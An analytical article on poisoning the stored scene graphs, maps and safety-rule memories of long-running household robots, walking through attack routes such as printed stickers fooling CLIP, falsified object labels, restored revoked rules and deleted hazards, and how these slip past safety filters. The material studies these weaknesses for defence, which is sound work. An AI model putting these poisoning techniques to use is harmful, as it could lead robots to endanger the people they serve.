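# Poisoning the stored scene graphs and remembered constraints of long-running robots

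## What a long-running robot stores, and what it means to poison it

A long-running robot works in the same building for weeks or months and keeps records from one task to the next of where the rooms and objects are, which areas it may enter, and what people have told it not to do. In a memory poisoning attack, someone gets a false entry into those records, and the robot relies on it in later tasks, perhaps long after the attacker has left.

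Robots have long kept maps, but Yan, Jia and Yang (2026) write in *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* that a language model now uses the map, along with object labels, timestamps and traces of past tasks, to decide what the robot should do next. They also point out that many benchmarks hide the effects of this stored information because experimenters reset the robot and its surroundings after every episode. A deployed robot carries its history from one task to the next and works in a space that people keep rearranging.

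Designers accept the risk because stored records make robots much more effective. Yan and colleagues ran 166 object-finding tasks in four scanned indoor scenes, with robots that differed only in their history. A robot with no memory reached the target in 24.1% of tasks. Robots that had each explored about half of the space reached it in roughly 54 to 58%. A new robot given the merged memory of both reached it in 77.1% of tasks with text requests and 82.5% with picture requests.

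In an imaginary household, Anna lives with her father and a small child in a bungalow with a cellar. A wheeled robot with one arm and a depth camera (a camera that also measures distance) works there. On Monday the robot drives through the rooms and builds its records. On Tuesday Anna asks it to bring her a mug.

### The map and the graph

The simplest record is a semantic map, which divides the house into cells of floor or small cubes of space called voxels and gives each a label such as "table" or "stairs". Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, compare a household robot's voxel map to a cache, where the perception software writes a label at coordinates (x, y, z) and the planning software reads it on every later cycle.

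A scene graph adds relations. Its nodes are objects, rooms or people, and its edges are relations such as "on" or "next to". Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues (2026), in *3D Scene Graphs*, a survey of the field, define it as

G = (V, V_g, V_f, E, E_f, [L])

Here V is the set of nodes and E the set of edges. V_g ties each node to the points it occupies in the 3D map. V_f and E_f attach attributes, such as a class label, a colour or the state "open". L sorts the nodes into layers, typically building, rooms, places and objects, and is in brackets because some graphs omit it. In Anna's house, the mug is a node with an "on" edge to the kitchen table, and the table belongs to the kitchen. Some graphs also have nodes for free space, with edges connecting those a robot can drive between. A hazard-free zone, a region that the stored map marks as safe to enter or work in, can therefore be stored like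 any other entry.

On Monday the robot added the mug to its scene graph in several steps. A segmentation model outlined the objects in each camera frame, and a detector labeled each outline. The software used depth readings and the camera's position to convert the outline into a cluster of points in space. It then compared this cluster with its existing nodes by distance, overlap and similarity of appearance, and either merged it into one of them or created a new node. When different views of an object produce different labels, some systems take a majority vote and others apply a Bayesian update, which weighs each new view against the evidence so far. The software can then add edges, using a geometric rule to pick pairs of objects that overlap or lie close together and a language model to supply the relation.

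Rotondi and colleagues warn that errors cascade through these stages, so an early mistake ends up as a duplicate node, a missing node or a wrong edge. Merging removes much of the noise, since other frames outvote a mistake in a single frame. It protects much less against a mistake that recurs from every angle, which is what an attacker who can leave an object in the room would try to cause.

In the last step, the planner reads the graph. The planner turns a task and a description of the scene into a sequence of actions. On Tuesday it receives Anna's request with the relevant part of the graph, and plans to drive to the kitchen table, grasp the mug and return. In the system of Yan and colleagues, the planner chooses at each turn between driving towards a remembered location and continuing to explore. Locations are stored to save the robot a search, but this also means the robot may cross the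 house relying only on the stored entry until the table is back in its camera's view.

### The store of rules

On Wednesday Anna tells the robot to keep drinks away from her laptop. The robot stores this instruction in its constraint memory, which holds the rules it was told or inferred and applies to later tasks.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, built a working example for robots that handle objects on a table. Their "Constraint Space" is a library of safety rules in plain text. For each new task, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) describes the scene, and a small trained model scores every stored rule for relevance. The planner receives the task, the image and the selected rules. Before the robot moves, a second vision-language model, the Safety Inspector, checks the plan and either passes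 it or sends back a corrected set of rules for another attempt. After three failures, the system calls for human help. In one demonstration on a physical robot, the direct plan for shelving a roll of tape had two steps. When the planner had the applicable rule, the robot first moved a nearby pair of scissors out of the way.

The library grows during use. When the Inspector finds that a rule was missing, and a further model approves the correction, the system updates its store:

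C_{t+1} = C_t ∪ ΔC_t

C_t is the library at time t, ΔC_t is the set of new rules, and ∪ joins the two sets. The formula never removes a rule. The Inspector can leave an unsuitable rule out of the current plan, and the system learns from this to skip the rule in similar scenes, but the rule stays in the library. This hardly matters for a research system, but people in a household change their minds, so a household robot needs a separate mechanism for revocation, the withdrawal of a stored rule by someone entitled to withdraw it.

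A stored rule also has no effect until the selection step picks it. On 150 combinations of task and scene that were not in its training data, the selection model found 37.48% of the applicable rules, compared with 24.32% for a text-similarity search. Low recall leaves real hazards uncovered, which can help an attacker if a missed rule would have blocked a dangerous plan. It can also hinder an attacker, because a false rule may never reach the planner.

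Some rules are about places. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024), a person can tell a robot to avoid an area behind caution tape, an expensive rug or a workout corner. An object detector finds the named thing in the camera image, depth readings project its outline onto the floor, and the software adds that patch to the set of states the robot must never enter. This update is a union too, so the forbidden region can grow but not shrink. Even without an attacker, one vague description in a simulated home gym produced a forbidden region about four times the true size.

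### The safety filter

A safety filter enforces a forbidden region by changing the robot's commands when they would take it out of a set of states defined as safe. Santos and colleagues build their filter with reachability analysis, which computes the states from which the robot could no longer avoid the forbidden region. Control barrier functions are another common tool.

Let x be the state of the robot, for example its position and heading, and u the command to its motors. The state changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u, where f(x) is what happens without any command and B(x) describes how commands act on the state. A control barrier function h assigns each state a number. The safe set consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0, and one can read h as a safety margin: positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge, negative outside. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the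 condition that a filtered command must meet in the standard form:

∇h(x)ᵀ (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The gradient ∇h(x) describes how h changes with the state, so the left side is the rate at which the margin changes under the command u. On the right, α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. It limits how fast the margin may shrink, allowing a quick decrease when the robot has plenty of room and none at the edge. According to *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), engineers often choose a linear function, α(h) = γh, with a positive constant γ. Among all commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's command.

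For Anna's cellar stairs, let the margin h be the robot's distance to the top step minus a buffer of 30 centimetres, and let γ be 1 per second. With a margin of one metre, the robot may approach at up to one metre per second. At 20 centimetres the limit is 20 centimetres per second, and at zero the robot may not come any closer. Under this rule the margin never falls below h(0)e^(−γt), where h(0) is the starting margin and t is the time elapsed. If the robot starts in the safe set, this bound is never negative, so the robot stays in the set.

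The guarantee is a statement about h. If the software computes h from a stored map that is missing the staircase, the proof still holds, but it doesn't protect the robot from the staircase.

### Fooled, out of date, or poisoned

If the robot arrives at the kitchen table on Friday and does not detect the mug, glare may have made the detector misread a single frame. That error ends with the next good frame, unless something saved it. The child could also have carried the mug off, which would make the entry stale, meaning it was true when the robot wrote it but no longer is. If somebody arranged for the robot to store a false location, the store is poisoned.

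Poisoning differs from fooling the camera in that it writes an error to the robot's stored data. In Iranmanesh and Liu's simulated household, a wrong label from a printed sticker remained in the voxel map after the sticker had left the camera's view. Removing the sticker, or even replacing the detector, does not by itself repair an entry the robot has already saved.

Stale entries also persist, and they are normal in this field. Rotondi and colleagues note that graphs quickly go out of date as scenes change, that most systems keep a single estimate of the world without its uncertainty, and that letting unconfirmed entries decay is still an open problem. A stale entry and a poisoned one can be identical in the store, but an attacker chooses which entry to make wrong. Ordinary change mostly affects things that move, such as mugs and chairs, so a designer might reasonably leave walls and staircases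 unchecked for months, and an attacker could target those entries instead.

### Three things worth falsifying

An object's label is the most obvious target. Suppose there is a bottle of drain cleaner under Anna's sink, and its node in the graph has the label "dish soap". The false label has no effect for two weeks, until Anna asks the robot to wash the child's cup. The planner then looks up dish soap and gives the robot a correct route to the drain cleaner.

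A revoked rule that is still in force causes harm differently, because its text may be genuine and only its status false. While Anna's father was in hospital, she told the robot it could stack boxes in the hall outside his bedroom. She withdrew the permission when he came home with a walking frame. If an attacker restores the old rule, or keeps the withdrawal from reaching the store, the robot goes on stacking boxes where he walks at night. A store that can only add rules might produce the same result without an attacker, so this target is the hardest of the three to distinguish from neglect.

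With a false hazard-free zone, the stored map marks the landing at the top of the cellar stairs as ordinary floor. The robot takes the short way past the stairs with a basket of laundry, and a filter that computes its margin from the map does not slow the robot down. A downward-facing sensor that detects drops could still stop the robot, if it has one. Marking a hazard that does not exist usually deprives the family of a service instead of endangering anyone, but a robot that will not enter the bathroom cannot help a man who has fallen there.

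### How a false entry gets in

Attacking through the camera requires the least access. Iranmanesh and Liu assume the attacker is a visitor or an insider who has brief access to the home and no access to the software. This route is best suited to poisoning object labels, because the perception software writes them.

People can also add entries by speaking or writing. In Santos and colleagues' formalism, a human may add a constraint at any time during operation, and the notation has no term for that person's identity. Written text can reach the robot through its camera too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that a robot's model may treat a printed sign as part of the scene or as an instruction. If a robot learns from human intervention, an attacker can intervene to teach it that a restricted area is fit to drive through.

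A poisoned entry may also come from another robot. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the new robot did well because it inherited the memory of two others. It would have inherited their errors the same way, though they did not test this. They propose that each shared entry include what was observed, when, by which robot, and how fresh the observation remains, which is a simple form of provenance record.

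Software access gives an attacker the most control over what a robot stores. A robot's components exchange messages through middleware, the best known being the Robot Operating System (ROS), and Liu and colleagues list message tampering, weak authorization and faulty configuration among its risks. Someone with enough access can edit the store without deceiving a camera or microphone, or load an older copy that still contains rules that have since been revoked.

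### Where two surveys place the threat

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, May 2026) draws on more than 500 papers and sorts attacks by the capability they exploit: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and the "agentic system", which adds lasting memory, tools and self-modification. It puts memory poisoning in the last category, separate from attacks on perception, and lists its dangers as repeated unsafe behaviour and long-term loss of reliability. The evidence for these dangers in robots is thin, because all three attacks in the survey's memory-poisoning table target language-model agents, although the evaluation of one includes an agent for autonomous driving. At this point in the survey, it is a reasonable inference, not a demonstrated result, that a poisoned memory can make a household robot repeat a dangerous action.

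The July survey by Liu and colleagues follows a system from training data to deployment, and it is more relevant to Anna's house. They write that a poisoned memory entry may misrepresent a user preference, an object's location, a tool's capability or a safety rule. The survey puts the example of a robot learning to treat a restricted area as passable under a separate heading, on feedback from execution. It also describes attacks on the rules inside a safety checker, after which the checker may keep enforcing constraints that are formally valid but wrong in meaning.

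Neither scheme has an obvious single category for a sticker that ends up as an entry in the robot's map. The attack starts in perception and continues in memory, so a test that stops when the sticker is removed would miss the effects that remain in memory. Liu and colleagues identify the same gap in the available benchmarks, which they say lack tests of how long poisoned memory keeps affecting a system.

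## How a stored error reaches the safety filter: analysis of published designs

A safety filter should stop a dangerous command even when the planner has relied on a false entry. Whether it can depends on where the filter gets its information. Filters that only prevent collisions can work from the shape of the surroundings, but shape does not show that water ruins a laptop or that a floor is wet. Several recent designs therefore compute their limits from labels, maps or scene graphs, so a false entry in that data can lead the planner to issue a dangerous command and the filter to allow it.

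Three published designs make it possible to trace such an entry step by step. Reading a design can establish that a false entry could lead to a dangerous movement, but not how often this would happen on a working robot. That depends on how often errors get in, where the robot drives and what other sensors it has. None of the three teams planted a false entry, though two describe ordinary perception mistakes that followed the same path.

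### What the guarantee covers

The theorem behind a barrier filter keeps the robot in the set C of states where the margin h(x) is at least zero. Let W be the set of states that are safe in the actual house. Staying in C keeps the robot out of danger only if

C ⊆ W

so that every state with a non-negative margin really is safe. The theorem doesn't supply this premise. It has to come from the software that builds h.

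The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists the requirements for the safety filter's guarantee: a safe starting state, a valid barrier, a valid model of the robot's motion, commands that the robot can carry out, some mathematical regularity, and consistent timing. A false map entry makes the barrier invalid, but the other requirements can all still hold. The motors can respond correctly and the software can solve its equations on time while the robot stays inside a set that wrongly includes the cellar stairs.

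Much of the work on safety filters that tolerate bad perception addresses errors in the robot's estimate of its own state, rather than errors in its stored map. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) addresses the problem that the barrier condition needs the robot's true state x, while the controller has only an estimate of it. *GUARDIAN* (2026) goes further and proves safety for a robot whose perception is under attack, provided that the attack and the estimation error are small enough, but it takes the safe set as given. The theorem therefore helps when the robot is wrong about its own position, but if the stored map has lost the staircase, it applies to the wrong safe set even when the robot knows its position exactly.

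### A laptop with the wrong label

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that stops a robot arm from carrying a cup of water over a laptop, without anyone having to state that rule.

The software first builds a map from roughly 50 to 200 depth-camera images. It outlines objects and merges their views, much as Anna's robot did on Monday. To label the objects, it uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as comparable vectors, and gives each object the category name whose vector is closest to the object's.

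It then queries a language model about each object, providing a description of the scene, the name of the held object and the label of the object in question. For a cup of water and a laptop, the query returns the pair (laptop, above), which marks an unsafe position; the pair (laptop, caution), which slows the arm's approach; and an instruction to limit rotation so that the cup stays upright.

To turn (laptop, above) into a limit on movement, the software copies the laptop's points upwards beyond the arm's reach and fits smooth closed surfaces, called superquadrics, around the resulting column. Each surface has a function g that is below 1 inside, equal to 1 on the surface and above 1 outside. The barrier is

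h(x) = g(x) − 1

where x is the position of the gripper. It is negative anywhere in the column of air above the laptop, and the filter changes any command that would take the cup in there.

Now suppose the map of Anna's house labels her laptop "tray". The software asks the language model whether a cup of water above a tray is safe, and the model correctly answers that it is. The cup and laptop therefore don't enter the list as a pair, and the software fits no column and creates no barrier for the laptop. The arm can then carry the cup over the keyboard while satisfying every constraint in the filter.

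Brunke and colleagues put each question about a position to the language model several times and take a majority vote. This reduces random errors in the answers but cannot correct a wrong label, because every repetition contains the same one. On a test set of over 50 constraints, the model found 99% of the correct ones when the software queried it about one pair at a time. This suggests that a correct label usually leads to the necessary rule, though the figure may be lower in an unfamiliar home because the team had adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on validation data.

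Several protections still work despite the error. The collision limits come from the object's points alone, so the arm still won't hit the laptop. The limit on rotation depends on what the arm is holding, so the cup stays upright. A laptop stored as a book might even keep the protection of the missing rule, because in the team's experiments a cup of water was also subject to constraints around books. A wrong name for the held object could do more damage. The design lets the arm carry a dry sponge over electronics and turn it freely, so the arm could do the same with a cup of water stored as a sponge.

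The experiments partly show what the missing rules normally prevent. People steered the arm by remote control while it held a cup of water near a laptop and books. With a filter that had only geometric limits, the arm violated a constraint in 41.9% of time steps on average, compared with 0% under the full filter. The geometric filter lacked every semantic rule, whereas one wrong label removes only the rules for one object. The 0% figure covers only violations of constraints that the system itself had generated, so a cup passing over a mislabelled laptop would not have counted.

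A design can avoid depending on a single label. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) stores a vector for each map cell, finds every label close enough to that vector, and applies the largest safety distance among those labels. If "tray" and "laptop" were both plausible, the laptop's larger distance would apply. In trials with a four-legged robot, the single most likely label was correct for 58.06% of obstacles, while the set of plausible labels contained the correct one for 90.73%. The obstacles included comic books and superhero figures, which are probably harder to label than ordinary furniture, but the trials did not include an attacker.

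CoSMO's formal guarantee holds only if an "expert" (a larger model or a person who checks the robot's perception after a short delay) supplies correct labels, and only once the relevant label is in the robot's dictionary. If no label in the dictionary is close enough to a cell's vector, the software adds no semantic safety distance and relies on the geometric map. The robot can therefore fail to keep extra distance from an unfamiliar hazard, as with Anna's laptop.

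### When old readings outvote new ones

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that lets a mobile robot infer hazards from what it sees. A vision-language model lists the safe regions in a camera image, such as the floor, and the unsafe ones, such as the area around a wet-floor sign. Another model finds the corresponding pixels, and the software removes any unsafe pixels from the safe region. The software then uses depth measurements to project both kinds of pixel onto a floor grid with cells 20 centimetres wide.

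For each cell, the software counts how many projected points were safe and how many were unsafe, and estimates

P(safe) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe)

The cell belongs to the safe set if this value is at least τ, a threshold the team set to 0.5. The barrier h(x) is the distance from the robot to the nearest edge of the safe set, and is negative if the robot is outside. Like CORE, *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) depends on an accumulated grid. It derives its limits from the distances in a map that a drone builds as it flies.

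CORE's filter limits the robot's speed towards a hazard to 0.25 × h metres per second, where h is the distance to the hazard in metres. A robot 0.4 metres from the edge of the stairs may therefore approach at 0.1 metres per second. If false readings have made the system treat the stairs as safe floor and the next hazard is 3 metres away, the limit rises to 0.75 metres per second. That is more than twice the top speed of 0.35 metres per second in CORE's safety calculation, so the filter would not slow the robot at all.

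CORE accumulates these counts during operation, but the paper does not describe saving them for the next task, clearing them, or giving old readings less weight. It presents CORE as a system that starts without a map. The following example therefore uses a hypothetical household robot that applies CORE's formula and keeps its grid from one day to the next.

Suppose the robot has stored 40 false "safe" readings for a cell at the top of Anna's cellar stairs, and every later reading is correct. After n unsafe readings, the estimate is 40/(40 + n). With a hypothetical threshold of 0.9, the cell still counts as safe after four unsafe readings, because 40/44 is about 0.91. The fifth lowers the estimate to 0.89, and the cell then counts as unsafe. With CORE's threshold of 0.5, the cell still counts as safe after 40 unsafe readings, and the 41st changes that. In general, with n_safe false readings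 and a threshold of τ, the cell counts as unsafe once the number of unsafe readings exceeds n_safe × (1 − τ)/τ.

The same formula gives the effort needed to clear a false hazard. The reading counts in this table and the threshold of 0.9 are invented.

| False readings stored in the cell | Correct readings needed at τ = 0.5 | Correct readings needed at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 "safe" | 41 | 5 |
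| 400 "safe" | 401 | 45 |
| 40 "unsafe" | 40 | 360 |
| 400 "unsafe" | 400 | 3,600 |

Correction becomes harder in proportion to the length of the false history. A higher threshold makes a false clearance easier to undo but a false hazard much more persistent.

A reading here is a single projected point, so a cell can collect many quickly. The camera on the team's physical robot has a focal length of 552 pixels, which makes a 20-centimetre cell about 22 pixels wide at a distance of five metres. If the software keeps every pixel, one image could add dozens of readings. Forty false readings might then come from a single bad image, and one good image might correct them. A robot that had stored the landing as safe floor every day for a month would have far more readings to outweigh.

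The robot would also have little time to correct the stored error. CORE keeps only points between three and seven metres away, because nearby obstacles block the camera's view of the wider scene and depth estimates get worse beyond seven metres. A robot driving straight at the stairs at 0.35 metres per second would therefore collect usable readings of a given cell over four metres, or about 11 seconds. The vision-language model needs more than four seconds for each answer, so two or three fresh judgements would have to outweigh everything in the store. The robot would get no further readings of that cell over the last three metres.

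Ravichandran and colleagues account for perception errors in their guarantee. Their model detected 85% of unsafe regions in test images. Using a cautious lower bound of 75%, and assuming that this rate is the same in every context, they calculate that the robot will complete at least 90% of its trajectories safely. They acknowledge that the assumption is not conservative, and without it the guarantee falls to 75% of trajectories. An attacker would look for the contexts in which detection keeps failing, so neither figure describes safety under attack. The calculation also covers only hazards that the robot fails to detect, and leaves out cases in which the robot detects a hazard but old readings outweigh the detection.

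CORE succeeded in 95% of 60 simulated runs and 86.6% of 30 runs on a physical robot, and the team attributed none of the failures to the safety filter. The failures came from misjudging the context or placing hazards in the wrong location. In one simulated hospital run, the vision-language model listed a bin and a table as obstacles but omitted a wet-floor sign that was visible in the image. The sign was never included in h, so the filter did nothing to keep the robot away from it.

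The team also tested a filter with only geometric information, which prevented none of the unsafe behaviour in simulation or on the physical robot. The researchers chose goals to send the robot towards hazards, so these results show what happens once a route leads to a hazard missing from h, not how likely an ordinary errand is to take such a route.

### A rule that never activates

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps safety rules inactive until they are relevant to the scene. The system advises a planner in simulated household tasks but does not change motor commands. It is therefore a safety filter only in a looser sense, and a barrier filter could still operate underneath it.

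The system maintains a scene graph whose nodes have changeable states, such as "open" or "hot", and fixed tags, such as "flammable" or "heat source". The rules refer to tags and not to particular objects, which allows one fire rule to cover oil, paper and cloth. Each rule has the form

r = ⟨mode, φ, ψ, V⟩

Here φ is a dangerous pattern in the graph, ψ is an intended action that would make the pattern dangerous, and V is the condition that resolves the danger. The mode specifies whether the rule needs an intended action. A rule against putting food on a dirty plate needs one, while a rule against leaving something flammable beside a heat source applies whatever the robot plans to do next.

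The software activates a rule only when it finds an exact match in the graph. It then adds instructions to the planner's prompt on how and when to remove the danger. Without a match, the planner receives no instructions from that rule.

The fire rule matches only when one object is flammable, another is a heat source, and the two are next to each other. If a bottle of oil is beside Anna's stove but its node lacks the tag "flammable", the rule does not match, even though the graph has the correct position for both objects. The rule's text in the library is unchanged, so someone who inspected only the library would find nothing wrong.

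The wrong tag is also hard to remove during a task. After each action, a vision-language model proposes an update that can add nodes, change states, and add or remove edges, but the format has no field for changing an existing node's tags. The system builds a new graph from fresh images at the start of the next episode, so the published design limits a wrong tag to one episode unless the model repeats the mistake. A robot that saved its graph for weeks would keep the error for as long.

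The system carries forward its experience memory, which contains instructions refined from earlier successes and failures. The software opens a record for a rule only after the rule has activated. If a wrong tag keeps the rule from activating, the system records no failure to learn from, even if the oil catches fire.

The system can also record false successes. To decide whether the robot resolved a danger, the software checks V against the graph. If the graph wrongly shows that a stove is off, the check passes and the software stores the episode as a successful example. After three such examples, the system revises its instructions for that rule. A temporary error in the graph could therefore affect lasting memory. This follows from the design, but Sima and colleagues did not test it.

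With exact matching and a small open model as the planner, the full system completed 48.7% of tasks while handling all the triggered risks, compared with 18.4% for the planner alone. The figure fell to 24.0% when the system selected rules by textual similarity instead. Rebuilding the graph at every step would remove old mistakes sooner, but it reduced the figure to 40.0%, partly because the system forgot hazards that were out of view. Exact matching and a persistent graph were therefore the better choices on these tasks, which contained ordinary perception errors and no attacker.

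Sima and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate graph makes both rule activation and the later checks less reliable, and they mention small and partly hidden objects as typical causes of inaccuracy. Their experiments did not measure how much a single wrong tag would reduce safety. *RoboSafe*, another system for robots that follow language-model plans, generates its safety conditions from both long-term memory and current observations, which might give it another chance to detect the oil.

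### Deleted and invented hazards

A false entry can remove a real hazard from the stored scene or add one that does not exist. Deleting the cellar stairs from the scene puts dangerous states into C, so C is no longer contained in W and the filter may let the robot fall. Adding a nonexistent staircase to the hall takes safe states out of C. The filter's guarantee still protects the robot, but it has less room to work in and may stop or take a detour.

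Larger safety zones can keep a robot from reaching its targets. Wang and colleagues ran 2,195 simulated navigation episodes in which the robot failed as soon as it entered the safety zone around an object. When the robot chose a single label for each obstacle, it entered a zone in 13.1% of episodes and reached all its targets in 18.4%. Giving every obstacle the largest safety distance reduced zone entries to 8.9%, but success fell to 8.7%. With CoSMO's sets of plausible labels, the robot entered a zone in 9.8% of episodes and succeeded in 13.8%. Wang and colleagues explain that larger zones often blocked the narrow corridors and doorways of the scanned homes. They expect smaller losses in warehouses and hospital corridors, where a robot can usually drive around them.

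False hazards can also arise by accident. In CORE's simulated tests, noise in the depth measurements put "ghost obstacles" into the barrier that kept the robot from finishing safe tasks. Someone watching would probably notice a robot that won't cross an empty hall, but a deleted hazard can go unnoticed until the robot reaches it. That makes deletion the more dangerous error, even if it is less common.

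Errors also differ in how much stored data must be wrong. In a grid like CORE's, one false unsafe cell is enough to lower h around it, which may block the robot in a narrow doorway. One false safe cell in the middle of a staircase changes little, because the surrounding cells still keep the robot away, so deleting the staircase means changing many cells. A single label error can affect a whole region or rule. One wrong word removes the whole column of air above Anna's laptop from the unsafe region, one missing tag disables the fire rule for the oil, and an overlooked wet-floor sign affects every cell around it that is in view. On this analysis, labels should have stronger protection than individual cells.

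Designers can favour caution by making hazards easy to add and hard to remove, as the threshold of 0.9 does in the counting example. CoSMO goes further by making each label and its safety distance permanent once they are in the dictionary, so the robot's free space can only shrink as it learns about new hazards. A later false entry therefore cannot reduce the distance for "stairs", but if the first distance stored is too small, nobody can correct it either.

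An invented hazard can also endanger people. CORE's guarantee assumes that an update never turns the robot's current position from safe to unsafe. If a false hazard appears under the robot, h becomes negative and the barrier condition no longer allows the robot to stand still. It has to move towards the edge of the supposed danger zone, even if someone is standing there. A false hazard farther away can change the robot's route. In Anna's bungalow, a falsely blocked hall might leave only the way past the cellar stairs, and if the map has also lost the stairs, the detour leads straight to them.

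## Experiments that plant false labels and facts in a robot's stored scene

Two 2026 studies put false information into a running system and recorded what the robot did. Iranmanesh and Liu deceived the camera of a simulated household robot and traced the resulting wrong label through the map to the object the robot grasped. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, bypassed the camera and rewrote facts in the scene description that a language-model planner reads. Both attacks worked in a large share of trials, but every trial ended with the task in which the false information first appeared.

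### A printed word becomes an object's label

The sticker attack exploits a weakness in CLIP, the model that compares pictures with text. A picture of an object's printed name can match the text of that name about as well as a picture of the object does.

Iranmanesh and Liu used HomeRobot, a benchmark in which a simulated robot must find an object, carry it to a receptacle and put it down. The detector DETIC outlines the objects in each camera frame and supplies their positions. CLIP then compares each outlined region with the text of the request. If the best match scores above a threshold, the software replaces its DETIC label and treats it as the requested object. The label then goes into a voxel map of 5-centimetre cubes, which the controller uses to decide where to drive and what to grasp.

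For the attack, the researchers placed one sticker with the requested object's name on a flat surface along the robot's expected route. They left the real object in place, farther from the starting point, so the robot would come across the sticker first.

The standard robot rarely completes this task, which made the attack's effect hard to measure. Of the 1,199 episodes in the validation set, it completed only 10. It failed to find the object in 860, to pick it up in 159 and to reach the receptacle in 121. In the other 49, it failed only at the final placement. Iranmanesh and Liu kept the 10 successes and these 49 because the robot had found and carried the right object in all of them, so a wrong pick under attack was unlikely to be an ordinary failure.

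With the sticker in place, the robot picked up something other than the requested object in 40 of the 59 episodes, an attack success rate of 67.8%. The attack succeeded in 7 of the 10 episodes the robot had fully completed before (70.0%) and in 33 of the other 49 (67.3%). These rates are effectively the same, since one different outcome among the 10 would change the first rate by 10 percentage points.

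The researchers call 67.8% an exact figure because they used every episode that qualified. It is exact for those 59 episodes, but they make up less than 5% of the 1,199 in the set, and they are the ones that suited the robot best. A robot that gets lost before it reaches the mug may also get lost before it reaches the sticker. A more capable robot would complete many more of the episodes, and nobody knows what the rate would be for those.

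In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker. In the other three, it picked up a knife that was partly hiding the sticker. The outlined piece of the image included some of the printed text along with the knife, and CLIP scored the whole piece as a match. The robot carried the wrong object to the receptacle in all 40 episodes. It put the object down in seven of them and failed to in the other 33, as it had failed without the attack.

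Most of these outcomes would be a nuisance in Anna's house, where she would ask for a mug and get a piece of paper. The simulator also makes the sticker easy to take, because it does not model contact and lets a pick succeed whenever the gripper is close enough. A real gripper might not be able to peel a sticker off a table. The knives are more worrying, since a robot that hands someone a knife instead of the requested object could injure them, but there were only three such cases, all accidental.

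### Why raising the threshold does not help

One obvious repair is to demand a closer match before the software changes a label. CLIP's score is the cosine similarity of two vectors,

s = (v_image · v_text) / (‖v_image‖ ‖v_text‖)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In episodes without stickers, things other than the requested object scored between 0.17 and 0.25, and the requested object scored between 0.28 and 0.30. Iranmanesh and Liu set the threshold at 0.28.

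This leaves a designer very little room in setting the threshold, because similar objects start to pass as the target below 0.25, and above 0.30 the real target never passes and the robot finds nothing. The researchers describe 0.28 as the only workable value, though by their own ranges 0.26 or 0.27 would separate ordinary objects from targets just as well.

None of these values would exclude the sticker. Its text is the same as the name in the request, so the researchers argue that it scores in the same range as the real mug, 0.28 to 0.30. Any threshold that accepts the mug would therefore also accept the sticker.

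The 40 successful attacks show that stickers often reached the threshold, but the paper gives no measured distribution of their scores. The distribution matters because if stickers usually scored above 0.30, a designer could add an upper limit to reject suspiciously good matches. The ranges for ordinary objects also come from a "representative set" of episodes of unstated size, and a gap of 0.03 could easily close in a home with different objects.

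In the 19 failed attacks, the robot behaved just as it had without the sticker. Iranmanesh and Liu conclude that the sticker never scored above the threshold in those episodes, which they attribute to the viewing angle, objects blocking the view, or an outline that cut off part of the text.

### Stored in the map but still in view

The paper's main claim about memory is that the wrong label continues to mislead the robot after the sticker has left the camera's view. In several episodes, the robot labelled the sticker early, explored for some seconds and then returned to pick it up. In all 40 successful attacks, the robot used coordinates from the map for the grasp, and the software did not recheck what was there. However, the paper reports that the sticker was visible to the robot when it made the pick.

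The result therefore has two possible explanations. The stored label may have been enough by itself, in which case the robot would have gone for the wrong object even if someone had removed the sticker. Or the sticker may have caused the robot to mislabel the object again as it approached, in which case an attack on perception alone would have had the same outcome. The controller reads only the map, which supports the first explanation, but the perception software processes every new frame and could have renewed the wrong label right up to the grasp.

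A test to separate these explanations would have to remove the sticker after the robot stores the label and before it picks anything up. The map might keep the label, or new images of the empty tabletop might clear it. In 37 of the 40 cases, the robot picked up the sticker itself, so removing it would have left nothing to grasp. A better test would place the sticker next to an object that stays behind, such as the knives.

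*Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) ran this kind of removal test on a different type of system, vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The researchers showed a policy an adversarial patch, an image pattern designed to mislead it, and removed the patch partway through the episode. In one condition, the robot then recovered in 39.3% of episodes, while undisturbed runs with the same time remaining all succeeded. The damage grew as the patch influenced more of the robot's actions. A brief deception can therefore affect a robot after it ends. However, the experiment did not involve a stored map, and the effect may have lasted because the robot had already moved into a bad position.

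Iranmanesh and Liu's experiment also does not show how the false label would affect the next task, because each episode had a single request. CLIP scores each object against the current request, and the paper describes the override both as relabeling the object and as marking it as the goal. If a long-running robot saved the label "mug", the entry could mislead it whenever Anna asked for a mug, but if it saved only that the object was the current goal, the error would disappear with her next request.

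### A weakness the researchers added

The unmodified HomeRobot agent would have resisted the attack because it labels objects with DETIC alone, and printed words do not affect DETIC's labels. Iranmanesh and Liu state that they added CLIP, and they justify this by pointing to other robot systems that use it to identify objects. They report fooling one of these, a navigation agent called EmbCLIP, but give no success rate. Their result applies to designs in which CLIP determines an object's final label, and does not show how many household robots have such a design.

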